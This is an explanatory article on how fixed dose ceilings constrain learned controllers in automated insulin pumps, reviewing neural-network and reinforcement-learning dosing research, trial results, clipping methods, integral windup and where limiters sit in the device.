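# Fixed dose limits around learned controllers in medical devices, with the insulin pump as the main case

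## How an automated insulin pump works and where the limits sit

An automated insulin delivery system is a wearable medical device for people with diabetes. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, a program called the controller calculates an insulin dose, usually every five minutes, and a small pump delivers it. The controller may learn some or all of its behavior from data. Engineers set minimum and maximum doses that the controller cannot change, and it can choose any dose within that range. Other medical devices use the same arrangement, but insulin delivery is a demanding case because too much or too little insulin can kill, and people wear the pump day and night with no clinician watching.

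### Insulin and its two dangers

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin, the hormone that lets the body's tissues take up glucose from the blood. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024), which describes an experimental delivery system built to keep untrusted dosing software safe, reports that 8.4 million people have the disease. All of them need insulin from outside the body. The body releases some glucose around the clock, and a steady trickle of insulin, called basal insulin, covers that. A meal brings much more glucose, so the person takes a larger single dose, called a bolus. A bolus can also bring down a high glucose reading.

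A person's insulin needs vary too much for any fixed dose schedule to fit for long. *Coming of age* (Thabit and Hovorka, 2016), a review of the field, puts the average variation within one person at about 30% overnight and 20% during waking hours. Even without illness, needs can range from a third of the planned amount to three times the planned amount. This variation is the main argument for automation, but it also makes a dose limit hard to set, because a limit high enough for a day when needs triple would allow a threefold overdose on an ordinary day.

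Glucose below 70 mg/dL counts as hypoglycemia, the main danger of too much insulin. A severe episode can cause loss of consciousness, seizure and death within hours. Glucose above 180 mg/dL slowly damages the body, mostly the blood vessels, but a severe lack of insulin leads to diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can kill within days. *Infusion‐Site MSSA as the Source of Confirmed Toxic Shock Syndrome* (2026), a case report on a nine-year-old pump user, notes that a kinked tube or an empty reservoir can bring on ketoacidosis within hours, because pumps hold only rapid-acting insulin and the wearer has no long-acting dose in the body. Someone whose pump fails at bedtime may therefore be ill by morning.

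Even rapid-acting insulin takes 10 to 15 minutes to start working after it is injected under the skin, and peaks after one to two hours, according to Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*. Thabit and Hovorka estimate that its effect ends after three to five hours, while Venugopalan and colleagues estimate up to six. Once injected, the insulin can't be removed. Stopping the pump only withholds later insulin, so the remedy for a dose that proves too large is to eat sugar.

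A controller that makes a decision every five minutes makes 12 to 24 more decisions before the first dose peaks. If it used only the glucose reading, it would add more insulin each time because the reading would still be high. Controllers therefore keep a running estimate of insulin on board, the insulin already delivered that has not yet acted, and subtract it from the dose they would give based on the reading alone.

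The subtraction needs one more number, the correction factor, which is how far one unit of insulin lowers a given person's glucose. One imaginary patient can serve for the worked figures throughout. This patient has a basal rate of 1 unit per hour, a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit and a target of 120 mg/dL. The usual sum for a correction is

dose = (glucose − target) / correction factor − insulin on board.

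At a reading of 220 with no insulin still active, the dose is 100/50, or 2 units. If 1.5 units of an earlier bolus have yet to act, the dose is half a unit. The same arithmetic shows that a small error can be dangerous. If this patient receives one unneeded unit at 120, with no food to absorb it, glucose heads for 70, the edge of hypoglycemia. Two unneeded units, the correct dose at 220, would take it to 20, which is life-threatening. Glucose in a real body does not follow a straight line all the way down, but the scale is about right, and two units at 120 could still cause an emergency.

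### One turn of the loop

Each cycle begins at the sensor, a thin electrode that measures glucose in the fluid between the cells. Glucose in that fluid lags blood glucose by 5 to 15 minutes, which matters most after meals and during exercise. The readings also have some error, which Thabit and Hovorka put at 9 to 11% on average for devices of the mid-2010s. For the example patient, a 10% error at 120 mg/dL changes the calculated dose by about a quarter of a unit.

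The US Food and Drug Administration treats the controller as a device in its own right. Its *Product Classification* defines an "interoperable automated glycemic controller" as software that calculates doses from glucose and other inputs and commands a separate, connected pump. The software may run on a phone or on the pump itself. In GlucOS, each new reading prompts the software to calculate a delivery rate from recent glucose values and doses, then send it to the pump as a temporary basal command lasting 30 minutes. Normally another command replaces it five minutes later. If none arrives, it expires after the 30 minutes.

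Controllers differ in how they calculate a dose from glucose readings. A proportional-integral-derivative controller adds three terms, based on how far glucose is from target now, how far it has been from target over time, and how fast it is changing. This method is simple and easy to inspect, but it reacts only after glucose has begun to stray. Model predictive control uses a mathematical model to forecast glucose over the coming hours and picks the dose with the best forecast. This helps compensate for insulin's delay, as long as the model fits the patient. In one randomized crossover study cited by Al-Dhaleai and colleagues, personalized model predictive control kept glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 74.4% of the time, compared with 63.7% for proportional-integral-derivative control, with no significant difference in time below 70 mg/dL.

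A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which training fits to data. It can supply a forecast to another controller or set the dose itself. Isaacs (2026) reports in *Diabetes Dialogue* that networks of this kind had reached phase 3 trials by October 2026. Reinforcement learning trains a dosing policy by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good glucose levels. Because errors could harm real patients, researchers train the policy on simulated ones.

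Learned controllers range from familiar formulas that adjust a few parameters for each user to networks whose workings nobody can follow. Hand-written code can also be hard to follow. Venugopalan and colleagues counted 1,192 lines, 63 inputs and settings, and 90 branch points in the central dosing function of OpenAPS, a widely known open-source system.

Time in range, the share of time a patient's glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, is the usual measure of how well all these controllers work. The American Diabetes Association recommends at least 70%, with less than 4% of the time in hypoglycemia. Before any human trial, developers normally measure time in range in a virtual-patient simulator, a computer model of how glucose responds to food and insulin in many different people. They can also use a simulator to run experiments that no ethics board would allow on people. Venugopalan and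 colleagues took a learned controller that kept 21 virtual patients in range for about 88% of the time and multiplied its doses by ten. With nothing limiting the doses, time in range fell to zero and the virtual patients spent the whole run in hypoglycemia.

### Propose, limit, deliver

The restraint is a short piece of machinery between the controller and the pump. The controller proposes a dose. A limiter, a separate and much simpler piece of code or hardware, cuts the proposal down to the permitted range. The pump delivers the result. If p is the proposal, L the lowest permitted dose and U the highest, the limiter computes

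d = min(U, max(L, p)).

A proposed dose between the lower limit L and the upper limit U passes unchanged. A dose above U becomes U, and a dose below L becomes L. L is often zero because a pump can only add insulin.

Whatever dose p the controller proposes, the delivered dose d lies between L and U, however the controller arrived at p. The main claim for the design is that one can know the worst dose without understanding the controller. The largest dose is the same even if the network learned from poor data or someone tampered with it. Venugopalan and colleagues borrow the idea from operating systems, where a small trusted monitor checks what untrusted programs try to do, and they say their version works "without having to know the internals" of the components it guards.

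Limits on a controller's doses are older than neural-network dosing. In 2016 Thabit and Hovorka noted that many control algorithms included "safety modules", which capped the rate of delivery, capped insulin on board, or suspended delivery when glucose was low or falling. A cap on the rate is a fixed limit, which stays the same whatever the patient's condition. The others are state-dependent limits, which the system recalculates as glucose and past doses change. The example patient shows why designers want both kinds. A fixed ceiling of 2 units per dose would allow the 2 units the patient needs at a glucose of 220, but it would also allow them at 120, when that dose would be wrong.

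Research controllers apply dose limits at different stages. The reinforcement-learning agents in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) output a number between 0 and 1, which the software multiplies by a fixed maximum bolus, so they cannot request a larger dose. They must also wait 60 minutes between boluses and stay under a daily cap, while basal insulin runs outside their control. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) uses more stages. A learned policy proposes a bolus, and the software moves it to the nearest entry on a grid of permitted sizes. A second network forecasts the dose's effect on glucose, an optimization step corrects proposals that look unsafe, and plain rules enforce hard limits. Only the grid and the plain rules support a claim about the worst dose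 the system could deliver. The forecaster may well prevent more problems day to day than any other stage, but it is a learned model and can be wrong.

That claim holds only if the limiter's code is correct and the controller cannot reach the pump any other way. The code must handle even odd cases, such as a proposed dose that is not a number (the result of dividing zero by zero, for example), which a carelessly written comparison can let through. The limiter also bounds the dose the software orders, which can differ from the dose that reaches the body. The simulation with the 0-to-1 agents allows for this difference by varying each accepted insulin dose at random by about 1%. Venugopalan and colleagues explicitly assume that the sensor and the pump hardware work as they should. A limit on each dose also does little by itself to limit the total over a night, since the maximum permitted dose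 can be repeated every five minutes.

A "fixed" limit is one that the controller cannot change, though people can. The twiist system, for example, is a pump that the FDA cleared for insulin-treated type 2 diabetes in October 2026. Bellini (2026) reports in *Diabetes Dialogue* that, according to clinicians who know the system, raising its maximum basal setting lets it correct high glucose quickly, even in users who seldom take a bolus. A higher limit lets the controller give more insulin when it is needed but also allows a larger overdose, so a person has to choose where to set it.

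### How far automation had come by late 2026

*Closed-loop therapy* (Royston, Hovorka and Boughton, 2025) describes hybrid closed-loop systems as the standard of care for type 1 diabetes. In a hybrid system, the controller adjusts the background delivery and sometimes adds corrections, while the user announces each meal, typically as grams of carbohydrate, and starts the bolus. Brynn Marks of the research charity Breakthrough T1D, in HCPLive's *What Would a Fully Closed-Loop System Do for Type 1 Diabetes?* (2026), adds that current systems also rely on users to announce exercise and even sleep. Meal announcements are valuable because insulin that starts only once the sensor has registered a meal arrives late. But *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (2026), a systematic review, points out that they are unreliable because people often misjudge their carbohydrates or forget to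 enter them.

The first products that work without meal announcements have arrived. In January 2026 the British company CamDiab announced CamAPS Liberty, a mode that needs neither carbohydrate counting nor pre-meal insulin (*Approval granted for the world's first, commercially available, fully closed-loop algorithm*, 2026). Hillis (*CamAPS Liberty*, 2026) says it doses more proactively than the company's hybrid algorithm but stays within safety boundaries already set in the pump. Nobody has studied it in pregnant women or children under 13, and Hillis says it is not for them. Diabeloop has US and European clearance for DBLG2, a controller that makes meal announcements optional, though the company does not yet call it a full closed loop.

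Glucose control seems to be somewhat worse when users don't announce meals, but how much worse is still uncertain. In a first trial of Medtronic's MiniMed Vivera algorithm, 24 adults spent 82.3% of the time in range when they announced every meal and 73.8% when they announced none, a difference of about two hours a day. Time below 54 mg/dL was 0.2 to 0.3% either way. The participants already had tight control, and Bellini notes that nobody has yet tested the algorithm in people who start with worse control. Among 2,335 users of Diabeloop's earlier controller, those who declared less than one meal a day averaged 67% of the time in range, against 72.5% for those who declared three or more. Users chose how often to declare meals, so the two groups may differ in other ways. *Fully closed-loop systems* (2026) reviews a camp study of 16 adolescents on an open-source system, who spent between 79.9%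 and 83.3% of the time in range whether or not they announced meals. With three days per method, the study was too small to detect a modest difference.

Until recently there was no agreed test for calling a system "fully closed-loop". Marks and colleagues published one on October 9, 2026, updating a 2009 Breakthrough T1D roadmap. According to Isaacs, the consensus does not prescribe a technology, so a neural network and a two-hormone pump face the same standard. The system must work without requiring users to announce meals or activity, although they may still bolus for a meal. It must also keep time below 54 mg/dL under 1%. Systems are then graded by time in tight range, 70 to 140 mg/dL. Class 3 requires more than 50%, which corresponds to roughly 70% in the ordinary range, Class 2 requires more than 70%, and Class 1 requires more than 90%. Class 1a adds 30 minutes of moderate exercise with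 no time below 54 mg/dL. Trials must also show that the system reduces distress and improves quality of life for participants who start out doing poorly on those measures, without making either worse for the rest.

In a hybrid system, a person starts each of the largest doses, and the controller makes smaller adjustments around them. Without meal announcements, the controller has to supply the insulin for a meal by itself, so its dose limit must be high enough to allow that much. The same limit also allows a meal-sized dose when the sensor shows a false rise in glucose and there is no meal.

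## What the learned component does inside the limits

Insulin controllers differ widely in how much of the dose comes from learning. Bellini notes that the twiist algorithm works from basal rates and correction factors that a person has programmed. Other products re-estimate a few such numbers for each user. In some research systems, a neural network reproduces the doses of an existing controller, and in others, a network has learned its own dosing policy by trial and error in a simulator. The more of the dose comes from learning, the less an engineer can predict the worst dose the controller might propose, and the more the device's safety depends on the limiter.

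### A few numbers for each user

The Omnipod 5, from the US company Insulet, is a tubeless pump whose disposable unit, the Pod, lasts up to three days. Its controller uses model predictive control with a one-hour forecast. It learns the user's total daily insulin, but its equations stay the same. The first Pod has no history, so the controller starts from the basal rates the user programmed. At later Pod changes, it recalculates the daily total from the insulin that recent Pods delivered, including boluses, and uses that total to set a new baseline rate. It then adjusts the dose up or down from that baseline every five minutes.

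Errors in this kind of learning take effect slowly. Suppose the estimate for the example patient is 20% too high, making the baseline 1.2 units per hour when the body needs 1. Over four hours that adds 0.8 units, enough to lower glucose by 40 mg/dL if the controller did not respond. But the controller cuts delivery long before then, as the sensor readings fall.

The iLet, from Beta Bionics, relies more on learned numbers. According to *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, a review of these systems, it needs only the user's body weight to start, and nobody enters a basal rate, correction factor or insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio. *Nutrition therapy in the era of automated insulin delivery* describes how the user reports each meal's type and whether it is usual, larger or smaller. The controller adapts meal doses over time, separately for each time of day, so the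 dose for a usual breakfast comes to depend on how earlier breakfasts went. A mistake in a learned meal dose has a larger effect than a mistake in a baseline rate, because a meal bolus delivers at once what the background supplies over hours.

In one trial, the 219 people who used the iLet increased their time in the target glucose range from 51% to 65%. The trial compared the iLet with injections, ordinary pumps and hybrid closed-loop systems, so the result is for the whole device and doesn't show how much the adaptation contributed. *Outpatient Randomized Crossover Comparison of Zone Model Predictive Control Automated Insulin Delivery* (2022) has the same limitation. It compared a predictive controller, whose settings the researchers' software updated weekly from each user's data, with a pump and sensor that left dosing to the user. The investigators concluded that the adaptation needed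 more refinement, and thought that people with different starting levels of glucose control might benefit more from it.

### Networks that copy a controller

Model predictive control solves an optimization problem at every step, which can be too much work for the small processor in a pump. Engineers can instead train a neural network to copy the controller. They run the original controller on many situations, record the dose it gives in each, and adjust the network until its doses match. To calculate a dose, the trained network needs only a fixed series of multiplications and additions. The purpose is to reduce computation, and a perfect copy would control glucose exactly as well as the original.

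Researchers at the University of Virginia tested such a copy, the Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas, against their own predictive controller. The university's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) reports that 15 adults with type 1 diabetes used each controller for 20 hours at a hotel, keeping as close to their daily routines as they could. All of them already used a commercial automated system, according to the trial's entry on MedPath, and they switched to a research pump and a prototype control platform for the hotel sessions.

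The two controllers performed almost identically. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report a time in range of 86.1% with the network and 87.5% with the original, a gap of about 17 minutes in a 20-hour session. Time below 70 mg/dL was 1.9% with the network and 1.8% with the original. The network needed one-sixth of the computation. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues conclude that machine learning may, for now, be more useful for reducing the computation that proven control methods need than for replacing them. That seems right, at least for this trial.

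Boris Kovatchev, who directs the Virginia center, sees the network as a first step, because a network could go on learning from the data of the person using the pump. While the network only copies the original controller, engineers can check its safety by comparing any of its doses with the original's. If it kept learning, a difference between the two could be an improvement or an error, and engineers couldn't tell which from the comparison alone.

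The same group later built AIDANET (Automated Insulin Delivery as Adaptive Network), which works without meal announcements, and then shrank its network to fit the hardware of existing pumps. The small version takes up 11 Kb of storage, down from about 3,500 Kb. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99% of the small version's doses differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.0317 units, and that none differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, presumably because both versions withhold insulin there.

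For the example patient, an error of 0.0317 units changes glucose by about 1.6 mg/dL, which is negligible, but it is also more than a third of the patient's background insulin for five minutes. If the small network erred by that much in the same direction for two hours, the errors in its 24 doses would add up to 0.76 units, or 38 mg/dL. The 99% figure doesn't show whether errors cancel or accumulate. It also doesn't limit the error in the remaining 1% of doses, which is about three of the 288 each day. A dose ceiling limits the size of those three doses, however large the small network's error.

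Six adults then used the small network for a week and their usual treatment for another week. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports that time in range was 66.4% with the network and 63.3% with their usual treatment. Time below 70 mg/dL was higher with the network, at 1.6% against 0.9%, or 23 minutes a day against 13. Both figures are well under the recommended limit of 4%, and with six people, neither difference between the treatments means much. During the network week, time in range was 57.1% on the day participants counted carbohydrates and 70.5% on the day they used a simplified meal bolus. It seems unlikely that counting carbohydrates made control that much worse, and Rodrigues and colleagues note that cautious insulin settings and uncontrolled diets may have affected the result.

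### When the controller has to notice the meal

Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Day #2 Highlights* (2026), a report from a diabetes technology conference, describes three parts of the full AIDANET system. A neural network uses recent glucose data to inform the dose. A second module detects glucose patterns that resemble a meal and delivers insulin in response. A third adjusts later dosing based on how the system has performed for the user.

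The largest completed trial had 34 participants, 12 of them adolescents. They used AIDANET for five days in a supervised hotel and seven at home, and the researchers compared the results with a period on the participants' usual treatment. Forlenza, Moscoso-Vasquez and colleagues report in *AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop* that average glucose fell from 177.9 to 163.8 mg/dL, while participants went from four meal boluses a day to none. Time with low glucose was no worse, within the margin the trial allowed. Type1Better's *Can insulin delivery be fully automated?* puts the gain in time in range at 6 percentage points, or about 13 for people who began with poor control, and most of it came at night. That is a little surprising for a system built to handle meals, though a controller also has the fewest disturbances to deal with overnight.

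The system did less well during exercise. Across 82 supervised sessions, glucose fell below 70 mg/dL 16 times, and each time the participant had to stop and take sugar. No reading fell below 54 mg/dL. A limiter can do little about insulin already in the body. Some participants also reported having less control and flexibility.

A longer study is meant to show how people use the system without anyone directing them. BiotechHunter's *AIDANET At Home Study* describes a plan for 40 adults to avoid announcing meals for four weeks, announce every meal for another four, and also use a mode that mixes the two. In early 2026, Close Concerns reported 22 participants. The study was due to end in July 2026, but its results don't seem to have appeared by early December.

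MiniMed's Vivera algorithm addresses the same problem, apparently without a deep network. Its developers describe a meal detector, a forecast and an adaptive correction. The algorithm detects an unannounced meal and estimates how much carbohydrate is not yet covered by insulin. It then looks for the largest bolus that doesn't push a four-hour glucose forecast below the target. If the user's glucose keeps running high or low, the algorithm adjusts its corrections over days. The forecast limits the meal dose, but a false rise in the sensor reading would distort it too.

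In the Vivera feasibility trial, participants announced every meal for three weeks, no meals for the next three, and whichever meals they liked for the last three. In the last phase, their glucose was in range 76.7% of the time, between the results of the first two phases. Close Concerns reported that in an earlier count of 14 adults, control improved over the three weeks without announcements as the algorithm adapted. A longer phase might therefore have narrowed the gap between announcing every meal and announcing none, but the fixed order of the phases makes this hard to judge.

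In a parallel study, participants aged 8 to 17 initially spent less time in range than older users, averaging 68% on MiniMed's existing system. With Vivera, they averaged 74% when they announced every meal and 65% when they announced none. Vivera can operate without announcements, but these users then fell short of the usual 70% goal.

### Learning a dosing policy by trial and error

A controller trained by reinforcement learning learns by trial and error, without an example to copy. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhao, Chaw and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for insulin dosing. At each step, the controller receives a state, which is a set of numbers describing the situation, in this case the past hour of glucose readings. It then chooses an action, here an insulin dose. The simulated patient responds, and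 the training program scores the outcome with a number called the reward. Training adjusts the network so that doses that led to high rewards become more likely in similar states.

Scoring only the next reading would teach the wrong lesson, since insulin takes one to two hours to peak. Training therefore aims for the highest total of future rewards,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With five-minute steps, hypoglycemia two hours after a dose is 24 steps away. If γ is 0.9, it carries only 8% of its full weight in the total. At 0.99 it carries 79%. A developer who picks the lower value has, perhaps without noticing, trained a controller on which delayed overdoses have little influence.

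A worse problem can arise if the reward simply deducts points for off-target glucose. Zhao and colleagues point out that a controller can then lose fewer points by causing an emergency, because the emergency ends the simulated run early. A day of 288 steps with a penalty of 0.1 each loses 28.8 points, while ten disastrous steps with a penalty of 1 each lose only 10. Zhao's team avoided this by keeping every reward between 0 and 1, so that each further step the virtual patient survives adds to the score.

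Dose limits also affect training. During training, the controller draws its doses at random around a preferred value, usually from a bell curve. If the curve is centered on 1.5 units with a standard deviation of 1, and the ceiling is 2 units, about 31% of the draws fall above the ceiling and are cut to 2 units. Another 7% fall below zero and are raised to zero. The controller therefore practices the two extreme doses far more often than intended. Zhao and colleagues instead used a beta distribution, which has no values outside its bounds.

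In the simulator, the learned controller kept glucose in range for a median of 87.45% of the time without meal announcements and caused no severe hypoglycemia. A separate safety module adjusted its doses according to the current reading and the trend. But the controller works from glucose readings alone, so it can't directly account for insulin on board. The example patient at 220 mg/dL may need 2 units or only half a unit, depending on earlier doses, and the past hour of readings may not be enough for a controller to distinguish the two cases.

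Ahmad, Beneyto and colleagues (2024), in *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems*, used reinforcement learning for a smaller task, setting only the size of the meal bolus. A conventional controller handles background insulin, and a separate detector looks for meals. Each virtual patient has 24 small networks, one for every combination of three meals and eight pre-meal glucose ranges, and each network can choose only from the doses listed for its range. A safety layer around the background controller suspends delivery when estimated insulin on board nears a maximum. The detector also ignores apparent meals between 11 pm and 6 am, because a false alarm would deliver a meal bolus to someone asleep.

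Even so, announcing meals worked better. Across 68 virtual patients, the automatic system kept glucose in range 71.2% of the time. A standard bolus calculator kept it in range 76.2% of the time, even with simulated errors in the patients' carbohydrate counts. Time below 70 mg/dL was 0.9% with the automatic system and 0.1% with the calculator. These figures can't be compared with the 87.45% from Zhao and colleagues because the simulators and meal schedules differ. Both sets of results come entirely from virtual patients.

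### What had reached the market

No deep-network dosing controller appears to have been on sale by early December 2026. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* sorts commercial systems into three main classes of control algorithm, including model predictive control. This classification is weak evidence, since manufacturers publish little about their code, and a network that copies a predictive controller might well be described as one. The companies' timetables also suggest that none was on sale. MedTech Dive reported in early 2026 that Insulet and Tandem both planned to submit fully closed-loop systems to the FDA in 2027. Vivera had only just entered its pivotal trial, the main study a company runs to support an application.

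### What the trials can show about safety

As of July 2026, Rodrigues and colleagues had found seven randomized trials of insulin systems that use artificial intelligence. None showed an increase in severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis. They judged the systems safe on current evidence but warned that the trials were small and short, a limitation that should carry more weight than their conclusion about safety.

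If serious events occur at a constant rate and none occur in n person-years of a trial, the result rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n per person-year. The six adults who used the small AIDANET network for a week had no serious events, but they contributed only 0.115 person-years. Their result is compatible with as many as 26 serious events per person per year, or one every two weeks. The Vivera trial, with 24 adults over nine weeks, had no serious events related to the device in about 4.2 person-years, which is still compatible with 0.7 per person per year. To rule out more than one event per hundred person-years, a trial would need 300 person-years without any.

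Participants in these studies also had more protection than a limiter gives. The Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas ran only under supervision in a hotel. The six AIDANET users spent about 36 hours in a hotel, then a week at home with remote monitoring, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET (MiniNET)*. These precautions are sensible for a first trial in people, but someone who buys the product will sleep at home with nobody monitoring the readings.

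The limiter makes the results harder to interpret. Marc Breton of the University of Virginia told the 2026 conference that AIDANET keeps the core safety protections of existing algorithms. The participants' glucose therefore reflects the dose d delivered after those protections have acted, not the network's proposal p. Two networks could propose the same dose whenever it is 2 units or less, but in an unusual situation one could propose 2.5 units and the other 25. Under a ceiling of 2 units, the pump would deliver 2 units in both cases, and no measurement of the patient's glucose could distinguish the sound network from the dangerous one. A good result supports only the combination of network and safeguards that the trial tested, so it does not justify loosening the safeguards.

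Investigators could separate the network's contribution from the limiter's by recording each proposed dose next to the delivered one and publishing how often, and by how much, they differed. If the limiter rarely changed a dose, the good results would be due mostly to the network. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a roughly similar hospital trial in China, with doctors in place of the limiter. A learned system recommended insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes, and the doctors adopted 98.9% of the recommendations. Patients spent 76.4% of the time in range, against 73.6% when senior endocrinologists set the doses. The acceptance rate suggests that the system largely determined the doses, although doctors who approve nearly everything may also have stopped checking closely.

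## A fixed ceiling on each dose

The simplest limiter compares every proposed dose with one number. With zero as the lowest permitted dose, the limiter's formula becomes

delivered command = min(max(proposed dose, 0), maximum).

The calculation takes two comparisons and needs no information about the patient.

The maximum can apply to a bolus or to a rate. A bolus ceiling of 2 units does not restrict how soon another bolus may follow, whereas a basal rate ceiling of 4 units per hour allows at most a third of a unit in each five-minute step, however often the controller repeats the command.

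### Three ways to impose the ceiling

Engineers can clip the dose after the controller has calculated it, build the permitted range into the network's output, or give the range to an optimizer as a constraint. In normal operation, all three keep the dose within the same limit, but they affect learning differently.

Clipping does not change the controller, so it works with any design. But once a proposed dose is above the ceiling, raising or lowering it slightly does not change the delivered dose, so training gets no signal to bring the proposal down. The problem is worse if the training data record the proposed dose instead of the delivered one. If the controller proposes 25 units and the limiter delivers 2, then 25 units will appear to lower glucose by only 100 mg/dL in the example patient. Recording the delivered dose avoids that error, and penalizing proposals above the ceiling restores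 the missing signal.

Building the range into the output means that the network can't express a dose outside it. A common method passes the network's raw output z through an S-shaped function:

dose = maximum / (1 + e^(−z)).

The scaled output always lies between zero and the maximum. Near either end the curve flattens, which slows learning. At 99% of the maximum, a small change in z moves the dose only about one twenty-fifth as much as it does at half the maximum. Raising the maximum later from 2 units to 4 also doubles every dose, including those that were right, whereas with clipping the same change affects only proposals above 2 units.

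A model predictive controller can include the ceiling in its optimization. It picks the series of doses with the best glucose forecast, subject to 0 ≤ dose ≤ maximum at every step. The lower bound is as important as the upper one. Without it, the optimizer might plan to give 1.5 units now and remove 0.5 an hour later. The limiter would pass the 1.5 units and later turn the −0.5 into zero, leaving the example patient with an extra half unit, which would lower glucose by 25 mg/dL more than planned. The upper bound affects timing. Under a ceiling of 4 units per hour, the example patient can receive only 0.25 units above basal in each step, so 2 extra units take 40 minutes. An optimizer that accounts for this can start 40 minutes before a forecast rise, but it then gives insulin earlier, based on a forecast that may be wrong.

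A constraint on the dose holds only if the optimizer finishes and returns a valid answer. A network that copies a constrained optimizer is trained only on permitted doses, but nothing forces its output to stay within the limit in unfamiliar situations. Both designs therefore still need a final step that reduces any dose above the ceiling to the ceiling.

### When the controller stays at the ceiling

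Proportional-integral-derivative controllers are prone to a long-known problem called integral windup. In an insulin pump, such a controller adds up how far glucose has been from target over time. If glucose stays high while the limiter holds the dose at the ceiling, this sum keeps growing even though a larger sum can no longer increase the dose.

Suppose the integral term adds 0.02 units per hour for every hour that glucose spends 1 mg/dL above target. The example patient's glucose stays 100 mg/dL above target for three hours, under a ceiling of 4 units per hour. Ignoring the other terms, the proposal reaches the ceiling after 90 minutes and is 7 units per hour by the end. If glucose then returns to target, the proposal is still 7, and the pump keeps delivering 4 units per hour to someone who needs 1. The sum shrinks only while glucose is below target. At 70 mg/dL, the proposal would take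 another three hours to drop below the ceiling. The proportional and derivative terms would cut the dose sooner, but the accumulated error would partly offset them.

The usual remedy is to stop adding to the sum whenever the limiter is active. The proposal then begins to fall as soon as glucose drops below target. This requires the limiter to send the delivered dose back to the controller, which also needs that figure to estimate insulin on board. OpenAPS, the open-source system with the long dosing function, gets it from the pump. After each command, the software checks that the pump acknowledged it, then queries the pump again to confirm that the new rate took effect.

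Learned controllers can wind up in a less visible way. A controller that adjusts itself over days may raise its estimate of the patient's insulin needs after long periods of high glucose that were caused by the ceiling. One protection is to limit the adjustment as well as the dose. AndroidAPS, an open-source phone-based controller built on the OpenAPS algorithm, estimates from recent glucose whether the user is unusually sensitive or resistant to insulin. By default, it keeps that correction between 70% and 120% of the programmed settings.

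A limiter can also refuse an excessive command instead of clipping it to the limit. The *Pump Settings* page in the documentation for iAPS, an iPhone controller, describes both. If the software calculates a basal rate above the maximum, it sets the maximum, but if the user enters such a rate by hand, the current rate continues without any alert. Refusal makes sense for a typing error, but refusing an automatic command can leave the patient on an outdated rate, perhaps zero after a recent glucose low. With clipping, a broken controller that requests 25 units at every step delivers the largest permitted dose every time. A request that far out of range is better evidence of a fault than of a need for insulin, so falling back to the programmed basal rate seems safer.

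### Where the ceiling sits

A ceiling protects only against faults in the parts of the system that come before it.

| Fault | Ceiling in the controller's software | Ceiling in the pump's firmware | Ceiling in separate hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learned component proposes a huge dose | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Another bug, or an attacker, alters the controller's commands | May fail | Holds | Holds |
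| The pump's own firmware runs the motor too long | Fails | May fail | Holds |

A ceiling in the pump's firmware, the permanent software inside it, still works if the phone running the controller crashes or sends faulty commands. OpenAPS caps its own requests, but it also relies on the pump to ignore any temporary basal rate above the maximum in the pump's settings. OpenAPS tells users to build only on approved, unmodified pumps because its safety features depend on the pump's.

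US rules regulate the pump separately from its controller. Under the FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022), a pump that accepts commands from an outside controller must keep operating safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds. If it loses contact with the controller, it must maintain safe therapy, for example by returning to a pre-programmed rate. The label must state the minimum and maximum basal rates and bolus volumes, but the rule doesn't set these values. The matching rule for controllers, which Innolitics reproduces in its database of FDA clearances, also requires safe operation when data are out of bounds.

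Parts that are legally separate can still share hardware. The Omnipod 5 algorithm runs on the Pod itself (FDA, 2025), and Medtronic's SmartGuard algorithm runs on the pump (Innolitics). This removes the wireless link between controller and pump as a source of faults. But a dose ceiling on the same processor as the controller could fail along with it, unless the designers keep the memory and timing of the two separate.

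Separate hardware could be a second processor or a circuit that counts the motor's movements and cuts its power after a set amount. Some pacemakers have such a circuit to stop runaway pacing. Tandem Diabetes Care describes "multiple software monitors" that provide redundant protection in its t:slim X2 pump, but these are not separate hardware. The pump's physical capacity is not a safeguard either, since the cartridge holds 300 units and the pump delivers a large bolus at about 3 units a minute.

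A ceiling closer to the motor usually has to be higher, because it must allow every legitimate dose for every user. The t:slim X2 permits manual boluses of up to 25 units and basal settings of up to 15 units per hour. For the example patient, a mistaken bolus of 25 units could be fatal. A hardware ceiling at that level would still stop a jammed motor control from emptying the cartridge, but a much tighter limit has to come from software that stores the patient's settings.

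### Who sets the number

Control-IQ, the automated dosing software on the t:slim X2, has some limits that only the manufacturer can change. Others depend on the basal rates and correction factor in the user's profile, which normally come from a clinician. Users of open-source systems can set several limits themselves. Because they build the software, a determined user could also edit the limits the developers meant to be permanent.

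When a ceiling is calculated from a patient's settings, an error in those settings changes the ceiling too. If the example patient's basal rate should be 1 unit per hour and someone enters 2, a ceiling of four times basal rises from 4 units per hour to 8. The higher baseline and the higher ceiling both increase the risk of too much insulin. An absolute limit stays the same despite the error, but it has to suit many patients.

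AAPS lets the user choose a maximum basal rate, up to a hard limit in the code that depends on the patient type the user selects. The documentation recommends setting the maximum to four times the highest programmed rate.

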